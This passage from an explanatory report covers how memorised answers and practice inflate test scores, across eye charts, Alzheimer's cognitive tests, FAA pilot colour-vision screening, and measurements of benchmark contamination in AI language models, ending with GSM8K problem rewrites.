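Starting from ±0.46 at six rings, the formula predicts 0.46 × √(3/45), or ±0.12, at 48 rings, which matches the measured value. At 18 rings it predicts ±0.21, slightly wider than the measured range. Precision improves more slowly after that, so Bach recommends 18 rings as a compromise between precision and what the patient will tolerate. He expects that a test with only four possible answers would need more.

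O'Connor, King and colleagues (2022), in *Using a Computerised Staircase and Incremental Optotype Sizes to Improve Visual Acuity*, tested 119 adults with randomly ordered pictures on a screen, using 63 to 149 trials per test. The limits were about ±0.08, but participants said the test took a long time, and the researchers considered it impractical for children in that form.

At the other extreme, Yu (2026), in *Comparison of best corrected visual acuity estimates between a custom-made digital chart*, used a screen with only one letter at each size. In 42 people, it gave nearly the same average score as the printed ETDRS chart and shortened the whole examination, including the choice of lenses, by about 50 seconds. But the standard deviation of the change between visits was 0.12, compared with 0.09 for the printed chart, a difference Yu considers small enough to call the two comparable. A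 lucky guess also has a larger effect on the shorter test, where one letter can improve the score by a whole line, or 0.1, compared with 0.02 on a chart scored letter by letter.

A clinic can also average the scores from several draws. In *Measuring Visual Function Using the MultiQuity System* (2014), Smolarek-Kasprzak, Nolan and colleagues reshuffled the letters on one computer chart three times and averaged the three scores. Averaging reduces the effect of a single hard draw.

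#### Calibrated letters

Designers can also try to make the symbols equally hard to recognise. The Landolt C uses the same ring every time and changes only its direction. Another screen test in the study by Smolarek-Kasprzak and colleagues uses just six letters, C, O, U, V, X and Z, which its designers selected to reduce differences in how easily people recognise them. However, a smaller pool makes guessing more successful. On a five-letter line with the three-of-five rule, six letters would raise the chance of a lucky pass from 0.9% to 3.5%.

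If a designer wants to keep letters of unequal difficulty, the program can correct for the differences. Suppose tests on many people show that one letter has a threshold 0.05 logMAR higher than average. The program can display that letter 0.05 logMAR larger, or use t + 0.05 in place of t when it calculates the probability of each answer to it. This correction is equating applied to single items, and it works only if researchers have measured every letter under the same conditions as the test.

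The LEA Symbols, four simple pictures for young children, show both the value and the limits of calibration. According to Campo Dall'Orto and colleagues, their designers slightly changed the size of each picture so that all four would have a similar threshold. But when the team tested another 52 adults, they scored about 0.1 logMAR worse with these pictures than with Landolt rings. Scores from the pictures and the rings are therefore not directly comparable, even if the four pictures are equally hard.

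### What people can still learn

A random draw stops people from memorising the answers, but they can still get better at taking the test. In *Visual acuities as measured with an automatic intelligent visual acuity chart projector*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a Chinese device that works without an examiner. The person leans their forehead against it, sees an E that appears to be 5 metres away, and moves a joystick in the direction the E points. The device checks each answer and chooses the next E.

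Fifty-three people took the test three times with at least ten minutes between sittings. On average, they needed 52.9 seconds the first time, 42.1 the second and 40.6 the third. The improvement after the first sitting was statistically significant, but the further 1.5-second gain was not. Luo and colleagues conclude that using the device once is enough to become familiar with it.

Being faster doesn't directly improve the result, because the device doesn't score speed. The acuity scores changed by an average of only 0.03 to 0.05 logMAR between the first sitting and the later ones, which the researchers describe as minimal. For the left eye, the average difference between the first and third sittings was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With 53 people, the standard error of that average is 0.09/√53, or about 0.012, so the difference is about four standard errors from zero and is probably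 real, though small. If the later scores were better, as the faster times would suggest, people gained about two and a half letters without being able to memorise anything.

Studies of other random tests mostly found smaller gains. Bach's participants improved by 0.008 on their second run, which may have been chance. In the study by O'Connor and colleagues, participants improved by 0.012 on the computerised pictures, which was statistically significant but less than one letter. The same paper reports a gain of 0.08, or four letters, on an on-screen ETDRS chart, although the researchers had reshuffled its letters between attempts. But it also gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and a P value of 0.08. With 119 people, that gain and standard deviation would produce a far smaller P value, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

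Luo and colleagues also compared the device with a standard printed chart in 100 people. The average difference was only 0.03, but the 95% limits ran from −0.26 to 0.31 for the right eye and from −0.34 to 0.39 for the left. Some people therefore got results about three lines apart, so a device that completely prevents memorisation can still be a poor measure of one person's eyesight. The researchers suggest that the screen tired people's eyes and that some may have given up early without an examiner to encourage them.

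#### Practice in Alzheimer's trials

Practice is a bigger problem for tests of memory and thinking, where people can find better ways of doing the task. Aschenbrenner, Hassenstab and colleagues (*Avoid or Embrace?*, 2022) studied this problem in DIAN-TU, a trial of two drugs in families with rare mutations that cause Alzheimer's disease, usually at a fairly young age. Gains from practice can hide a decline caused by the disease and make a drug's benefit harder to detect.

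The analysis included 190 people from the trial. Of these, 46 did not carry a mutation, 85 carried one but had no symptoms, and 59 already had symptoms. They took most of the tests every six months, for an average of between three and four years. The researchers combined the drug and placebo groups because the drugs had not affected the scores. They also analysed 184 similar people from an observational study, who took the tests every one to three years.

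The pen-and-paper tests used the same material at every visit. In one, the examiner read out a short story and the participant repeated what they could remember. The trial also had five computerised tests that drew new material at each sitting. They measured abilities such as reaction time, attention and memory for a shopping list.

People without a mutation got better at remembering the story, as expected. They improved by 0.2 standard deviations per year more in the trial than in the observational study, probably because they heard the story more often. Trial participants may also have tried harder because they hoped they were taking an effective drug. They improved on some other unchanged tests too, including one in which they repeated a list of digits backwards.

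Four of the five computerised tests showed no practice gain in people without a mutation. This fits the idea that new material stops people from benefiting from memory, but the computerised tests also measured different abilities from the paper ones, which could explain the result. Hearing a story again improves a score more than repeating a reaction-time test does. A better experiment would give one group the same story each time and another group a new one.

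The exception was One Card Learning, which shows playing cards one at a time and tests how well people learn them. Although the computer chose a new sequence at every sitting, people without a mutation improved, and so did people with a mutation but no symptoms. The latter group gained more from practice on this test than on any other. The group without a mutation improved faster, by 0.10 standard deviations per year (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18).

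Aschenbrenner and colleagues assume the participants had learned a strategy, because they couldn't have memorised the sequences. They might have grouped the cards by suit or into poker hands, or imagined them in different places along a familiar route. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because the researchers did not ask people how they remembered the cards. They also mention that the test's developers later made a shorter and easier version, which showed no practice gain in healthy young people tested at very short intervals. A long, hard test may give people more reason to look for a strategy.

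One way to deal with practice gains is to let everyone practise before the test that counts. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that one trial run is enough for the joystick. It might not be enough for the card test, because some of the practice gains in the Alzheimer's trial continued for years.

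## Pilots' colour vision tests, from printed plates to computer tests

Pilots have to recognise colours on cockpit displays, in signals from other aircraft and in airport lighting. For decades, the doctors who certify US pilots as fit to fly could test this with a book of printed plates. Each plate shows a number in coloured dots, surrounded by dots in other colours. The dots vary in size and brightness, so only their hue reveals the number.

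The eye senses colour with three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to red, green or blue light. People whose red or green cones are missing or abnormal may not be able to tell the number on a printed test plate from its background. *A Performance Comparison of Color Vision Tests for Military Screening* (Walsh, Robinson and colleagues, 2016) gives the rate of red-green deficiency as 8% in men and 0.4% in women. On one plate of the Ishihara test, the best-known set of plates, people with normal colour vision see 74 and many with a deficiency see 21.

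Candidates for flying jobs in the US Army had to read at least 12 of the 14 plates in a similar book, the Dvorine test. Someone who saw only dots could pass by reciting 12 numbers in the right order. Walsh and colleagues point out that the answers are easy to find online.

### How people learned the plates

During the Second World War, some men with poor colour vision got into the US Navy by memorising a copy of its plate test. *Comparison and Evaluation of American Optical Co. Pseudo-Isochromatic Plates* (Farnsworth and Reed, 1945) investigated whether a new edition would be harder to memorise.

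The old edition contained several clues besides colour. Each number had its own pattern of dots, and a white gap ran around many of the digits. Each page also had four plates, so anyone who recognised one could name the other three. The new edition had one plate to a page and used the same pattern of dots throughout, changing only the colours.

Three men with severe deficiencies memorised both editions. They named every plate correctly as long as the examiner kept to the printed order. When the examiner shuffled the plates, they still got everything right in the old edition but made many mistakes in the new one. Three people are a very small sample, but it makes sense that shuffling doesn't help much if a person can recognise each plate by something other than the number.

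Scores could also improve without memorising. Eight other colour-deficient men looked at both editions every day while an examiner corrected their mistakes and traced the digits for them. All improved, although one man with a severe deficiency never learned all the plates. Many said they had become better at looking and had not memorised anything. A further eight men followed an imitation of a treatment that some optometrists offered. They took vitamin pills, were told they merely lacked training, and practised naming the colours of individual dots. Their scores improved considerably too.

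Farnsworth and Reed saw no sign that anyone's colour vision had changed. Men with mild deficiencies gained most from this practice, which might also help them on plates they had never seen, and drawing plates at random would not remove that advantage.

Practice can also improve scores on the Farnsworth D15, in which people arrange coloured discs in order. In *Can the Farnsworth D15 Color Vision Test Be Defeated through Practice?* (2018), ten people with inherited colour vision deficiencies practised for as long as they wanted. Their average number of major errors fell from 8.7 to 2.5, and five people who lacked one type of cone got perfect scores. The discs are the same every time, so the participants may have learned to recognise particular discs, or found a better way to compare them.

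### The three computer tests

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began to accept computer tests in 2023. Its acting deputy federal air surgeon, Giovanetti (2023), told examiners in the 19 May memo *Color Vision Testing* that they could use any of three computer tests as well as the tests they already had. Since 1 January 2025, the FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners* (2025) has allowed only these three for pilots.

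| Test | What the applicant sees | Price in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour Assessment and Diagnosis (CAD) | A coloured patch moving across flickering checks | $8,829 |
| Rabin Cone Contrast Test | Coloured letters, each visible to one type of cone | $3,995 |
| Waggoner Computerized Color Vision Test | Dotted plates on a screen | $999, or $30 a month |

In the CAD test, the patch moves diagonally and the applicant presses one of four buttons to show where it ended up. *Medical legal validity of the use of the anomaloscope in the dyschromatopsia* explains that the small squares in the pattern change brightness at random every 50 to 80 milliseconds, while the patch differs from the grey background only in colour. The computer measures the weakest colour the applicant can still follow. The Rabin test shows letters in a random sequence, as the digital eye charts do, and gives separate scores for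 red, green and blue.

The Waggoner test is closest to the old books. In *New rules for color vision testing*, an article for the pilots' association AOPA, the examiner Brent Blue writes that the computer randomises the plates each time so that nobody can memorise the sequence. AOPA's *Color vision test not required if previously passed* describes the images in the new tests as randomly generated. These are different safeguards, because someone might still learn a fixed set of shuffled plates one by one, as the three men did with the Navy's old edition, but couldn't learn plates that the computer generates for each test.

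Normally, only first-time applicants and pilots who want a colour restriction removed have to take a computer test. Someone who passes doesn't have to take it again unless they develop certain illnesses or start taking a drug that can affect colour vision. Pilots who had already passed using a book of printed plates keep that result, so the new rule won't identify anyone who passed before 2025 by memorising the plates. New applicants who fail can still get a certificate if they are otherwise fit, but it limits them to flying by sight in daylight.

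### Why the FAA changed the tests

Bill Blank, an aviation medical examiner and retired eye doctor, writes in *New FAA Color Vision Tests* (2023) that computer tests replaced the printed plates because of cheating. He says cadets at the US Air Force Academy had memorised the book of plates, but the column gives no date or source for this.

*A New (Color) Vision for Pilot Safety and Performance* (Schutte, 2010), an article published by the Air Force, supports the story only indirectly. After trials of the cone contrast test at the Academy and a base in Texas, the Air Force identified a much higher percentage of candidates as colour-deficient. Schutte blames the older tests for classifying deficient colour vision as normal and doesn't mention cheating, though the increase could also have happened because earlier candidates had memorised the plates.

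The FAA's explanation doesn't mention memorisation either. In its answers to common questions, the FAA (2024) cites the spread of colour displays, doubts about whether the old tests were adequate for them, and a National Transportation Safety Board recommendation of a change for commercial pilots. It also says that examiners gave the tests inconsistently and that some gave them incorrectly. A statement quoted in AVweb's *FAA Makes Computer Color-Vision Tests Mandatory* adds that the colours of old plates deteriorate and that the new tests also detect blue-yellow deficiencies.

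Memorisation may still have influenced the decision. Walsh and colleagues, most of whom worked at a US Army laboratory, report that the armed services had to look for randomised tests because highly motivated candidates had memorised plates. In *Medical Certification Improvements?*, Blank (2025) says some people at the FAA believe that pilots cheat and that examiners pass people they shouldn't. Blue also thinks the FAA was responding to dishonesty, though he calls it "a problem that is not a problem" because accidents caused by colour blindness are so rare.

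There is good evidence that memorisation worried the armed forces, but the claim that it led the FAA to change its tests comes from two examiners. The FAA's stated reasons are enough to explain the change without cheating by cadets. They also overlap with the cheating explanation, since an examiner who always shows the plates in printed order makes them easier to memorise.

### Do the old and new tests agree?

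A new test can produce different results from an old one even if nobody has cheated. Gao, Kirkendall and colleagues (2023), in *Color Vision Testing, Standards, and Visual Performance of the U.S. Military*, gave six colour tests to 191 students, faculty and staff at the Air Force Academy and the Naval Aerospace Medical Institute. The tests included printed plates, the three computer tests and a lantern test, in which people name pairs of coloured lights. For comparison, the researchers used an anomaloscope, an instrument on which people adjust coloured lights until they match. It identified 58 of the 191 as colour-deficient.

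The plates, the computer tests and the anomaloscope did not differ significantly in identifying red-green deficiencies (P = 0.18), but they could still have disagreed about individual people. If one test wrongly failed five people and another wrongly failed a different five, their totals would be the same. Gao and colleagues found that the computer tests were better than plates at identifying and grading mild deficiencies. Results for blue-yellow deficiencies differed significantly between tests.

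The lantern was less precise and sometimes passed people with moderate or severe deficiencies. Reddix, Kirkendall and colleagues (2014), in an earlier presentation of what appear to be the same data, counted 14 people who failed the plates but passed the lantern. According to the cone contrast test, five had normal colour vision, six a mild deficiency, two a moderate one and one a severe one.

The plates failed six people with mild deficiencies whom the lantern passed, and this difference was intentional. The Navy adopted its lantern in 1954 so that it could keep people whose mild deficiency it did not consider dangerous, whereas the plates are supposed to detect any red-green deficiency. The other eight disagreements look like mistakes. The plates failed five people with normal colour vision, and the lantern passed three with moderate or severe deficiencies.

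Walsh and colleagues found that printed plates can be very accurate when conditions are good. They tested 133 military volunteers, 65 of them colour-deficient, using new books of plates under a daylight lamp. The volunteers presumably had little reason to cheat. The Dvorine plates detected the deficiency in 100% of right eyes and 98% of left eyes, compared with 97% for the cone contrast test and 86% for the CAD test.

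The same paper cites an Air Force study in which the Dvorine plates detected only 86% of deficient pilot applicants, even with the strict pass mark of 12 out of 14. With a pass mark of 10, they detected 50%. Memorisation could explain part of the gap between applicants and volunteers, but so could worn plates or poor lighting.

An applicant's result can depend as much on the pass mark as on the test. The FAA requires at least 55 for each colour on the cone contrast test. The Air Force required 75 at the time of the study by Reddix and colleagues, who classified scores from 55 to 70 as mild deficiencies. An applicant who scores 60 for green and 90 for the other colours would therefore pass by the FAA's standard and fail by the Air Force's with the same answers.

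The FAA says it bases its pass marks on what pilots need to do, so it may be right to accept people with mild deficiencies. But Gao and colleagues found that such people reacted more slowly in tasks resembling a pilot's work. In the 2014 analysis, people with a mild green-cone deficiency were slower than people with normal colour vision at telling apart coloured icons from a fighter cockpit (P = 0.039), though not significantly less accurate. With simulated runway approach lights, they were not significantly slower or less accurate. These comparisons involved only 10 people with mild deficiencies and 12 with normal colour vision, so they can't show where the pass mark should be.

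More applicants may fail after a change of test because the new test detects blue-yellow deficiencies that the old one missed, or because it has a different pass mark. The increase therefore does not measure how many applicants used to cheat. To measure cheating, researchers would have to give the same applicants familiar plates and new plates of equal difficulty, with something at stake both times.

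### Three chances to pass

An applicant who fails one of the FAA's three tests may try the others and needs to pass only one. Suppose that someone who ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck or error. If the results are independent, the chance of passing at least one is

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143,

or about 14%. Among 100 such applicants, about 5 would pass if they could take only one test, and about 14 would pass if they could take all three.

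The 5% is hypothetical, but printed plates have had roughly similar error rates. *Colour vision restrictions for driving* cites research on the Ishihara test in which applicants could make up to two errors. On the shorter editions, 6.7% of people with a green-cone deficiency and 1.6% of those with a red-cone deficiency could pass despite being severely affected.

The results would probably not be fully independent, because a person who can barely see one test's colours will probably struggle with the others. If the same people passed every test by mistake, the figure would stay at 5%, so the true figure is probably between 5% and 14%.

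Applicants' chances also vary widely around the average. Someone with a severe deficiency and a 1% chance of passing each test would have about a 3% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, while someone just below the pass mark, with a 40% chance each time, would have a 78% chance. The rule mostly helps borderline applicants, some of whom may be safe to fly.

It also protects people with normal colour vision from a mistaken failure. Walsh and colleagues found that the CAD test wrongly failed 10% to 15% of normal eyes. If each of the three tests wrongly fails 10% of people with normal colour vision, and the errors are independent, only one in a thousand (0.1³) would fail all three. The FAA could make false passes rarer by requiring two passes instead of one, but more people with normal colour vision would then fail.

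### Why applicants can't take the test at home

The FAA rejects tests that applicants take at home, including free trial versions. A practitioner has to give the test in person and verify the applicant's identity, as they would for a heart recording. The FAA accepts a result from another clinic or from the military only if the examiner can link it to the applicant.

Random letters or plates stop an applicant from learning the answers in advance, but a friend with normal colour vision could still take the computer test in the applicant's place unless someone supervises it. Supervision also makes it easier to control the equipment, although the FAA doesn't give this as its reason. Walsh and colleagues calibrated their cone contrast test once a month, which few people would do with a laptop at home.

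Blank wrote in 2023 that random tests are harder to cheat on, but in 2025 expected the new system to make cheating easier, without explaining why. Testing most pilots only once may be a weakness, because someone who sends a friend to take the test has to get past only one identity check, and the false result could then stand for the rest of their flying career.

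## An experiment on how much prior exposure raises an AI model's score

The effect of memorised answers is easier to measure in AI models than in pilots, because researchers can choose what a model is trained on. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) taught one copy of a model the answers to half of a test and a second copy the answers to the other half, then compared their scores.

### Why finding a leaked question is not enough

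A benchmark question and its answer can appear in a model's training data without changing the model's score. The model may no longer be able to reproduce the answer, or it may have learned enough about the subject to answer correctly without having seen it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models, which have had only the first and most general stage of training, write out whole test questions, with options and answers, that don't appear in their input. The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, including all 30 that leaked. Its new score would be 50. But it answered 50 of the other 70 correctly, or 71%, so it would probably have got about 21 of the leaked ones right anyway. The leak therefore probably added about 9 points to the original score, while the recalculation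 removes 30.

Even this estimate assumes that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that easier competitive programming problems were more likely to have equivalents in the published training data of the model Olmo 3.

Comparing models that are too old to have seen a benchmark with newer ones doesn't work well either. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine of the benchmarks none of the models was old enough. In a larger set of 69 models, the few old ones were much weaker than the rest. The estimated effect on one benchmark was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions.

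An audit that finds no exposure may simply have been too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of questions an auditor needs in order to detect contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

m ≈ (2.49 / αe)²

Here α is the share of questions the model has seen, and e is the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If the model has seen half the questions and e is 0.5, the auditor needs about 100 questions. If it has seen a tenth, with the same e, the auditor needs about 2,500. The formula was unreliable for small audits in the paper's experiments, but it shows why light contamination is hard to rule out. Even a successful audit doesn't measure how many points the exposure added to the model's score.

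### How LeakScale works

Singh wrote 2,048 new tasks, which LeakScale calls families because each comes in several wordings. Half involve querying a database in SQL, and half involve processing records in Python. Each task leaves out one detail, which the model has to choose from four options. A Python task might be to list every record whose value is at least some unstated threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options.

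The correct threshold can't be worked out from the task. Each task has a unique key, and a private list contains the correct value for each key. The prompt includes this explanation and a request to guess if the model doesn't remember the value. A model that has never seen the private list therefore has a 25% chance of being right, however good it is at programming.

Before the experiment, Singh ran the program with each of the four options on hidden data. To ensure that no two options were equally correct, Singh kept a task only if the right option always gave the right output and every wrong option failed on at least a quarter of the data sets.

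Singh then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights alone. For each model and programming language, adapter A learned the facts for 512 tasks and adapter B learned the facts for the other 512. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not. The exposure effect is the average, over all the tasks, of

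(share correct with the exposed adapter) − (share correct with the other adapter).

Both adapters attempt the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out. They also practised the answer format equally and trained on the same background material. Comparing an adapter with the original model would have been less fair, because the adapter might also have improved by practising the format.

The two models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, with about 7 billion and 31 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model attempted every task 16 times with each adapter, and the options appeared in different orders. The experiment produced 589,824 answers, including those from the original models and those to the reworded tasks.

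### What exposure was worth

| Model and language | Correct without exposure | Correct with exposure | Gain in points | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after change of schema or interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |
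| Average | 24.87% | 31.20% | 6.33 | 6.28 | 4.05 |

Without exposure, the models did no better than chance. Exposure raised the score in all four cases, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The larger model gained more on SQL but less on Python, so the experiment doesn't show that size alone makes a model more susceptible to exposure.

These gains are small compared with the gain from perfect memory. If a model remembers a share k of the facts and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, which is 0.75k above chance. A gain of 6.33 points therefore corresponds to remembering about 8% of the facts, and the largest gain corresponds to 14%. The models may instead have slightly preferred the right answer on many tasks, which would produce the same average.

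Singh's settings also affected the size of the gain. The training data presented each fact in two formats and repeated each format 32 times, far more than most accidental leaks would involve. But Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and a higher setting might have produced larger gains. Singh trained only one adapter per model and language for each half of the tasks, so the confidence intervals don't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

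Nobody should subtract 6.33 points from an ordinary benchmark score to correct for contamination. Ability could not help on these tasks, whereas on most benchmarks a good model already knows many of the answers, and memory can help only with the others. Suppose a model would get a share a of the questions right by ability and remembers a share k of the answers, regardless of which ones it could work out. The gain from memory is then

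k(1 − a).

The same amount of memorisation can raise two models' scores by very different amounts. With k at 8.4%, a model that would otherwise score 25% gains 6.3 points, while one that would otherwise score 90% gains 0.8.

### Rewording and redrawing

Singh also tested every task in two other forms. One was a paraphrase, and the other kept the task's structure but renamed the parts of the database or the fields in the Python records, so that "value" became "metric", for example. Almost all of the average gain remained after paraphrasing, and about 64% remained after renaming. The effect of renaming varied widely. It roughly halved the gain for Gemma on SQL, cut it by about 60% for Mistral on Python, and made almost no difference in the other two cases.

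The gain survived rewording because the right answer stayed the same. Rewording a question this way is like reprinting an eye chart in another typeface, where someone who has memorised the letters can still recite them because their order hasn't changed. LeakScale also kept each task's unique key, which the model had seen before. Ordinary benchmark questions don't have such keys, so memorised answers may help less there after rewording.

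If Singh had randomly assigned a new value to each key before the test, every option would have had a one in four chance of being right, and remembering the old value would not have helped a model. But LeakScale would then have measured nothing, because no ability can help a model work out a random value. Assigning new answers is more useful when a capable model can work them out, as when evaluators change the numbers in a maths question.

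This difference matters for audits that compare a model's scores on original and reworded questions. In LeakScale, exposure raised scores by an average of 6.33 points on the original tasks and 6.28 on the paraphrases. An auditor who looked only at the gap between the two would have found 0.05 points and concluded that exposure hardly mattered. *CleanScore* (2026) also reports that a paraphrase audit missed from about half to all of the exposure effect in its own experiments.

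Xiao and Cheng tested such audits on 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned with known exposure to a benchmark. Models trained on the original test questions scored 18.7 points better on them than on paraphrases, after a correction for difficulty. For models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice material, the difference was −1.2 points. The audit therefore detected memorised wording without wrongly flagging legitimate practice. But it missed the models trained on the paraphrases, which scored 9.1 points worse on the originals than on the paraphrases. Testing these models on newly written questions revealed the problem, because they scored 33.4 points worse on those than on the paraphrases.

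On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording had made the questions harder. Without the correction for difficulty, an auditor would have concluded that every model had memorised the test.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models by their scores on original questions and again on paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and newly written questions gave a correlation of 0.972. This suggests that contamination had raised most of the scores by similar amounts, if at all. But the models came from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for current models.

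A model can also gain on questions it has never seen in any wording. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the questions of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Its score rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether it trained on exact copies of the questions or reworded ones. Its score on a related benchmark barely changed. The model had probably learned how to handle this kind of puzzle, much as people may have learned a strategy for the card test in the Alzheimer's trial. Drawing new puzzles of the same kind would not remove that advantage.

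### What makes the effect large or negligible

LeakScale used one fixed amount of exposure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, varied the amount by training models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set of 5,000 competition problems. The copies replaced ordinary text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and had to write out solutions instead of choosing from options.

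Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test set scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 10 copies made up 0.2% of its training text and 100 copies made up 2%.

Yet even a single copy led most of the models to assign the solutions a much higher probability. Their loss on the test set fell below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a model could reach with unlimited clean training. An auditor who examined the probabilities could have found strong evidence of exposure in models whose scores had hardly changed.

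#### How much the model has to recall

Multiple-choice scores rise with much less exposure. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They held out 10,000 questions and inserted the others, with the correct answers, between 4 and 144 times. With 4 copies, a model with 350 million parameters scored 11 points higher on the questions it had seen than on the held-out ones. Schaeffer and colleagues' model of almost the same size gained very little from 10 copies of MATH.

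The type of answer probably explains much of the gap, though the designs also differ in other ways. A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas a model reciting a memorised solution has to get a long series of tokens right. With a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one only 2% of the time.

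Recitation is also easy to disrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. The scores of models with little exposure fell by about half, but those of heavily contaminated models fell to as little as a fortieth of their original value. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers and answers the same, the gain disappeared, unlike in LeakScale. Their small models seem to have memorised a particular sequence of text, whereas Singh's much larger models only had to connect a key with one of four values. Small size may not fully explain the result, since *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in models with up to 8 billion parameters, found that training on paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't help a model answer the originals.

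#### What the model learns afterwards

Further training can make a model forget the questions. Developers often measure training against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens for each parameter. Bordt and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters and inserted the questions when training was between one and two times the Chinchilla amount. After three times that amount, the model still did better on the questions it had seen. After seven times, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

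The pattern was similar in OLMo-7B, a larger model that was partway through its training. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

The advantage from having seen a question keeps shrinking only if the later training text is new. When Bordt and colleagues trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage shrank at first but then levelled off. The model also memorised a question better when its copies were spread throughout than when they were bunched together, even at the end of training.

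Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. After many steps, the share of an earlier update that remains is

w = ∏ (1 − γᵢλ),

where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the update, and only about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot the questions even faster than this. They estimate that Llama 3 405B, a model far too large for them to retrain, has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

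Heavy exposure may leave a lasting trace, however. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using slightly different question formats. The table compares the gains when the copies were spread throughout training:

| Parameters | Training, relative to the Chinchilla amount | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
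| 124 million | 1 time | 5.9 points | 54.2 points |
| 1.6 billion | 1 time | 15.6 points | 43.3 points |
| 1.5 billion | 7 times | about 1 point | 19 points |

With seven times the Chinchilla amount of training, including four copies of a question hardly raised the model's score, but including 144 copies still raised it. In a separate test, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted the questions early in training, and the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant at the end.

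*The Contamination Paradox* explains such differences by how much a model can memorise and how much it gains from memorising. A larger model can store more, and memorising a benchmark reduces the model's training loss more if the benchmark makes up a larger share of the training text. Both help to explain why a few copies of the benchmark can matter in a short training run and be negligible in a long one.

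But developers can't rely on forgetting if the questions leak into the data late in training. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of 70% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in data from the last stage of Olmo 3's training. LeakScale also tested its models straight after exposure, with no further training that could make them forget.

A developer could directly measure how much prior exposure raises a particular model's score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting some test questions in the training data and using the gain on those to estimate the gain on questions that leaked by accident. The estimate will be accurate only if the planted questions resemble the leaked ones in how often and how late in training they appeared.

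## School mathematics problems rewritten to check for memorised answers

Anyone can check for memorised answers by writing new questions and seeing whether a model's score falls, but only a developer can plant test questions in the model's training data. A popular basis for the new questions is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with 1,319 of them in the test set. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The model writes out its working, and a scoring program usually takes the last number as the answer.

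Two teams made new versions of GSM8K in 2024. One paid people to write a second set of matching problems, much as the ETDRS designers made several printed charts. The other turned existing problems into templates and used a computer to fill in new names and numbers, much as a digital eye chart can display new letters. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still disagree about what the results meant.

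### What new numbers can reveal

One GSM8K problem is about a child's toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The number of balls in the tube is

62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

To make a template, a researcher replaces each number with a variable and sets a range for it. Suppose the computer picks 46 blocks, 27 animals, 38 rings and a total of 231. The answer is now

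231 − (46 + 27 + 38) = 120.

A model that has memorised the answer still gives 14. A model that understands the problem gives 120, but so does one that has memorised the method of adding the first three numbers and subtracting the result from the last. To tell these two apart, the researcher also has to change the structure of the problem. For example, the child could have two identical tubes of balls, and the question could ask how many are in each.

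| Version | Memorised answer | Memorised method | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| New numbers | 14 | 120 | 120 |
| New numbers, two tubes | 14 | 120 | 60 |

A real model may recall some answers and work out others, and it may make mistakes on problems it is able to solve. Researchers therefore usually compare average scores on the old and new problems.

### A second set written by people

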